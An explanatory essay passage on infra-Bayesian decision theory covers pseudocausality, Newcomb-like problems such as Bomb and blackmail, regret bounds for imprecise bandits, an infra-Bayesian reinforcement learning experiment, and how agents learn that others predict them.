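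The difference is whether a harmful wrong prediction would lead to events that show it was wrong. If a blackmailer wrongly expects an agent to pay, he sends a threat and the agent refuses. In a version of Bomb with a perfect predictor, if the predictor wrongly expected the agent to take Right, she would put a bomb in Left, and the agent would then take Left. An infra-Bayesian agent with the right hypothesis would therefore refuse the blackmailer and adopt the policy of taking Left, even though it plans for the worst case.

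A little randomness repairs the transparent version. If the large box is full 1% of the time regardless of the prediction, a wrong prediction has a 1% chance of being exposed in each episode, and the chance that it remains unexposed falls below 1% after about 460 episodes. The agent can also supply the randomness itself by occasionally doing the opposite of what it intended and modelling the boxes as responding to the action it actually takes, though it loses a small amount of reward this way. Kosoy says that the method works but seems a little hacky, since she knows of no deeper justification for it. Another repair uses infinitely small probabilities but makes the mathematics much more complicated. A third option is to accept pseudocausality as the standard for a fair problem and not expect an agent to succeed on problems that don't meet it.

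### How quickly such an agent can learn

A learning theory should also say how much reward an agent loses while it is learning. Ordinary regret is the shortfall against the best policy for the actual environment. Infra-Bayesian regret uses a lower standard. Let V\* be the highest average reward that some action guarantees under the true hypothesis. After T rounds, the regret is

T · V\* − (expected total reward)

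Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) introduced a setting in which the agent repeatedly picks an action, or "arm", and nature chooses the outcome's distribution from a set that the agent has to learn. For a large class of such problems, the agent's total regret grows in proportion to the square root of the number of rounds. Its average regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero, becoming ten times smaller when there are a hundred times as many rounds.

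*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extends these results to a much broader framework. One of its examples is a self-driving car whose hypotheses describe physics and common driving habits but don't specify the quirks of individual drivers. Nature may respond to anything the agent did in earlier rounds, as long as its behavior fits the true hypothesis. An arm can also be a whole policy for one episode, so an agent can learn the value of "pay on tails" and "refuse on tails" directly if Omega tosses a new coin each time. But the number of policies grows quickly with the number of possible observations, and the paper's algorithm isn't computationally efficient.

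In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (October 2026), Kosoy and Pathak present a polynomial-time learner for a special case. Arms and outcomes are points in a ball, the reward is a linear function of both, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations connecting the arm to the average outcome. The learner's regret grows roughly as the square root of T, which is the best possible rate apart from logarithmic factors. They also show that several slight generalisations are NP-hard, so those probably have no efficient learner.

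The timid car fits this special case if its arms are policies. Let x be how often it holds its ground and y how often other drivers give way. The reward is 10y + 5(1 − x), and the true hypothesis is y = x. Kosoy and Pathak's kind of learner tries different values of x, learns how y depends on x, and moves towards always holding its ground. It earns close to 10 a round, while the Q-learner that compared single actions ended up with 5.

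This assumes that other drivers respond at once to a change of policy, but they go by the car's reputation, which may take months to change. If the car starts holding its ground today, people will still cut in front of it, so y = x is false from round to round. If the only true hypothesis left is "other drivers may do anything", the most the car can guarantee is 5(1 − x), and it goes back to always yielding. The designers could treat a whole year of driving as one round to give the car's reputation time to change, but the car would then have very few rounds to learn from.

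Aryal and colleagues implemented what they describe as the first infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. In a version of Newcomb's problem with $1 in the small box and $10 in the large one, the agent takes only the large box whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 55%, which is the correct threshold. However, they gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so the experiment shows that it chooses correctly once it has the right model, but doesn't test whether it can learn that model.

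Another of their experiments shows a drawback of worst-case planning. The agent chooses between two slot machines, and in a risky world the one that pays more often can also lose it 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky but an ordinary Bayesian agent believed that only 1% were, the Bayesian's median regret was about 610, against 9.6 for the infra-Bayesian. The infra-Bayesian did worse when 99% of worlds were safe and the Bayesian's beliefs were accurate, with a median regret of 39.6 against 0.4. Aryal and colleagues also report that their agent's regret still grows in proportion to time, so the program doesn't achieve the theory's square-root rates.

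### Finding out that someone is predicting you

An agent has to vary its policy and wait for others to react in order to discover that they respond to it. If the car holds its ground 40% of the time in one period and 60% in another, and other drivers respond at once, it needs about a hundred encounters in each period to be fairly sure that the change in their behaviour isn't chance. A car can easily have that many encounters, and so can a shop that many people try to cheat. In such cases an agent can learn from experience much of what UDT recommends, including refusing blackmailers who check its policy before they threaten.

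Experience helps far less with Bomb. For someone who values her life at $10 million, taking Left is the better policy only if the predictor errs less than about once in 100,000 predictions. To be 95% confident of this, she would have to watch about 300,000 predictions without seeing an error. She also could not safely learn from cases with real bombs, since learning guarantees usually apply only when an agent can recover from its mistakes.

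Learning needn't make an agent updateless, either. The agents in Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer's *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) also learn to make decisions when the environment predicts them, and they generally choose as EDT recommends. An EDT agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem but refuses to pay Omega in the mugging, so a learner's success in the first is no evidence that it would pay in the second. Their theory guarantees reasonable behaviour only in the limit of long experience.

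In Nesov's original mugging, an infra-Bayesian agent with the right hypothesis pays, and it keeps paying if Omega asks again every week about the same toss. But it couldn't have learned the hypothesis from this game, because it has only seen one side of the coin. It might have learned from other games that Omega keeps its promises. If it hasn't, it pays only because of its prior, and the regret bounds don't help, because they concern problems the agent faces repeatedly.

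Kosoy thinks the moment from which an agent should be updateless is a subjective choice. Her interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked which moment someone who adopts infra-Bayesianism at 40 should choose. Kosoy said she hadn't really thought about it, but her first answer was birth. On that answer, the person should follow the policy that would have looked best at birth, given that they were going to spend their first 40 years doing something else.
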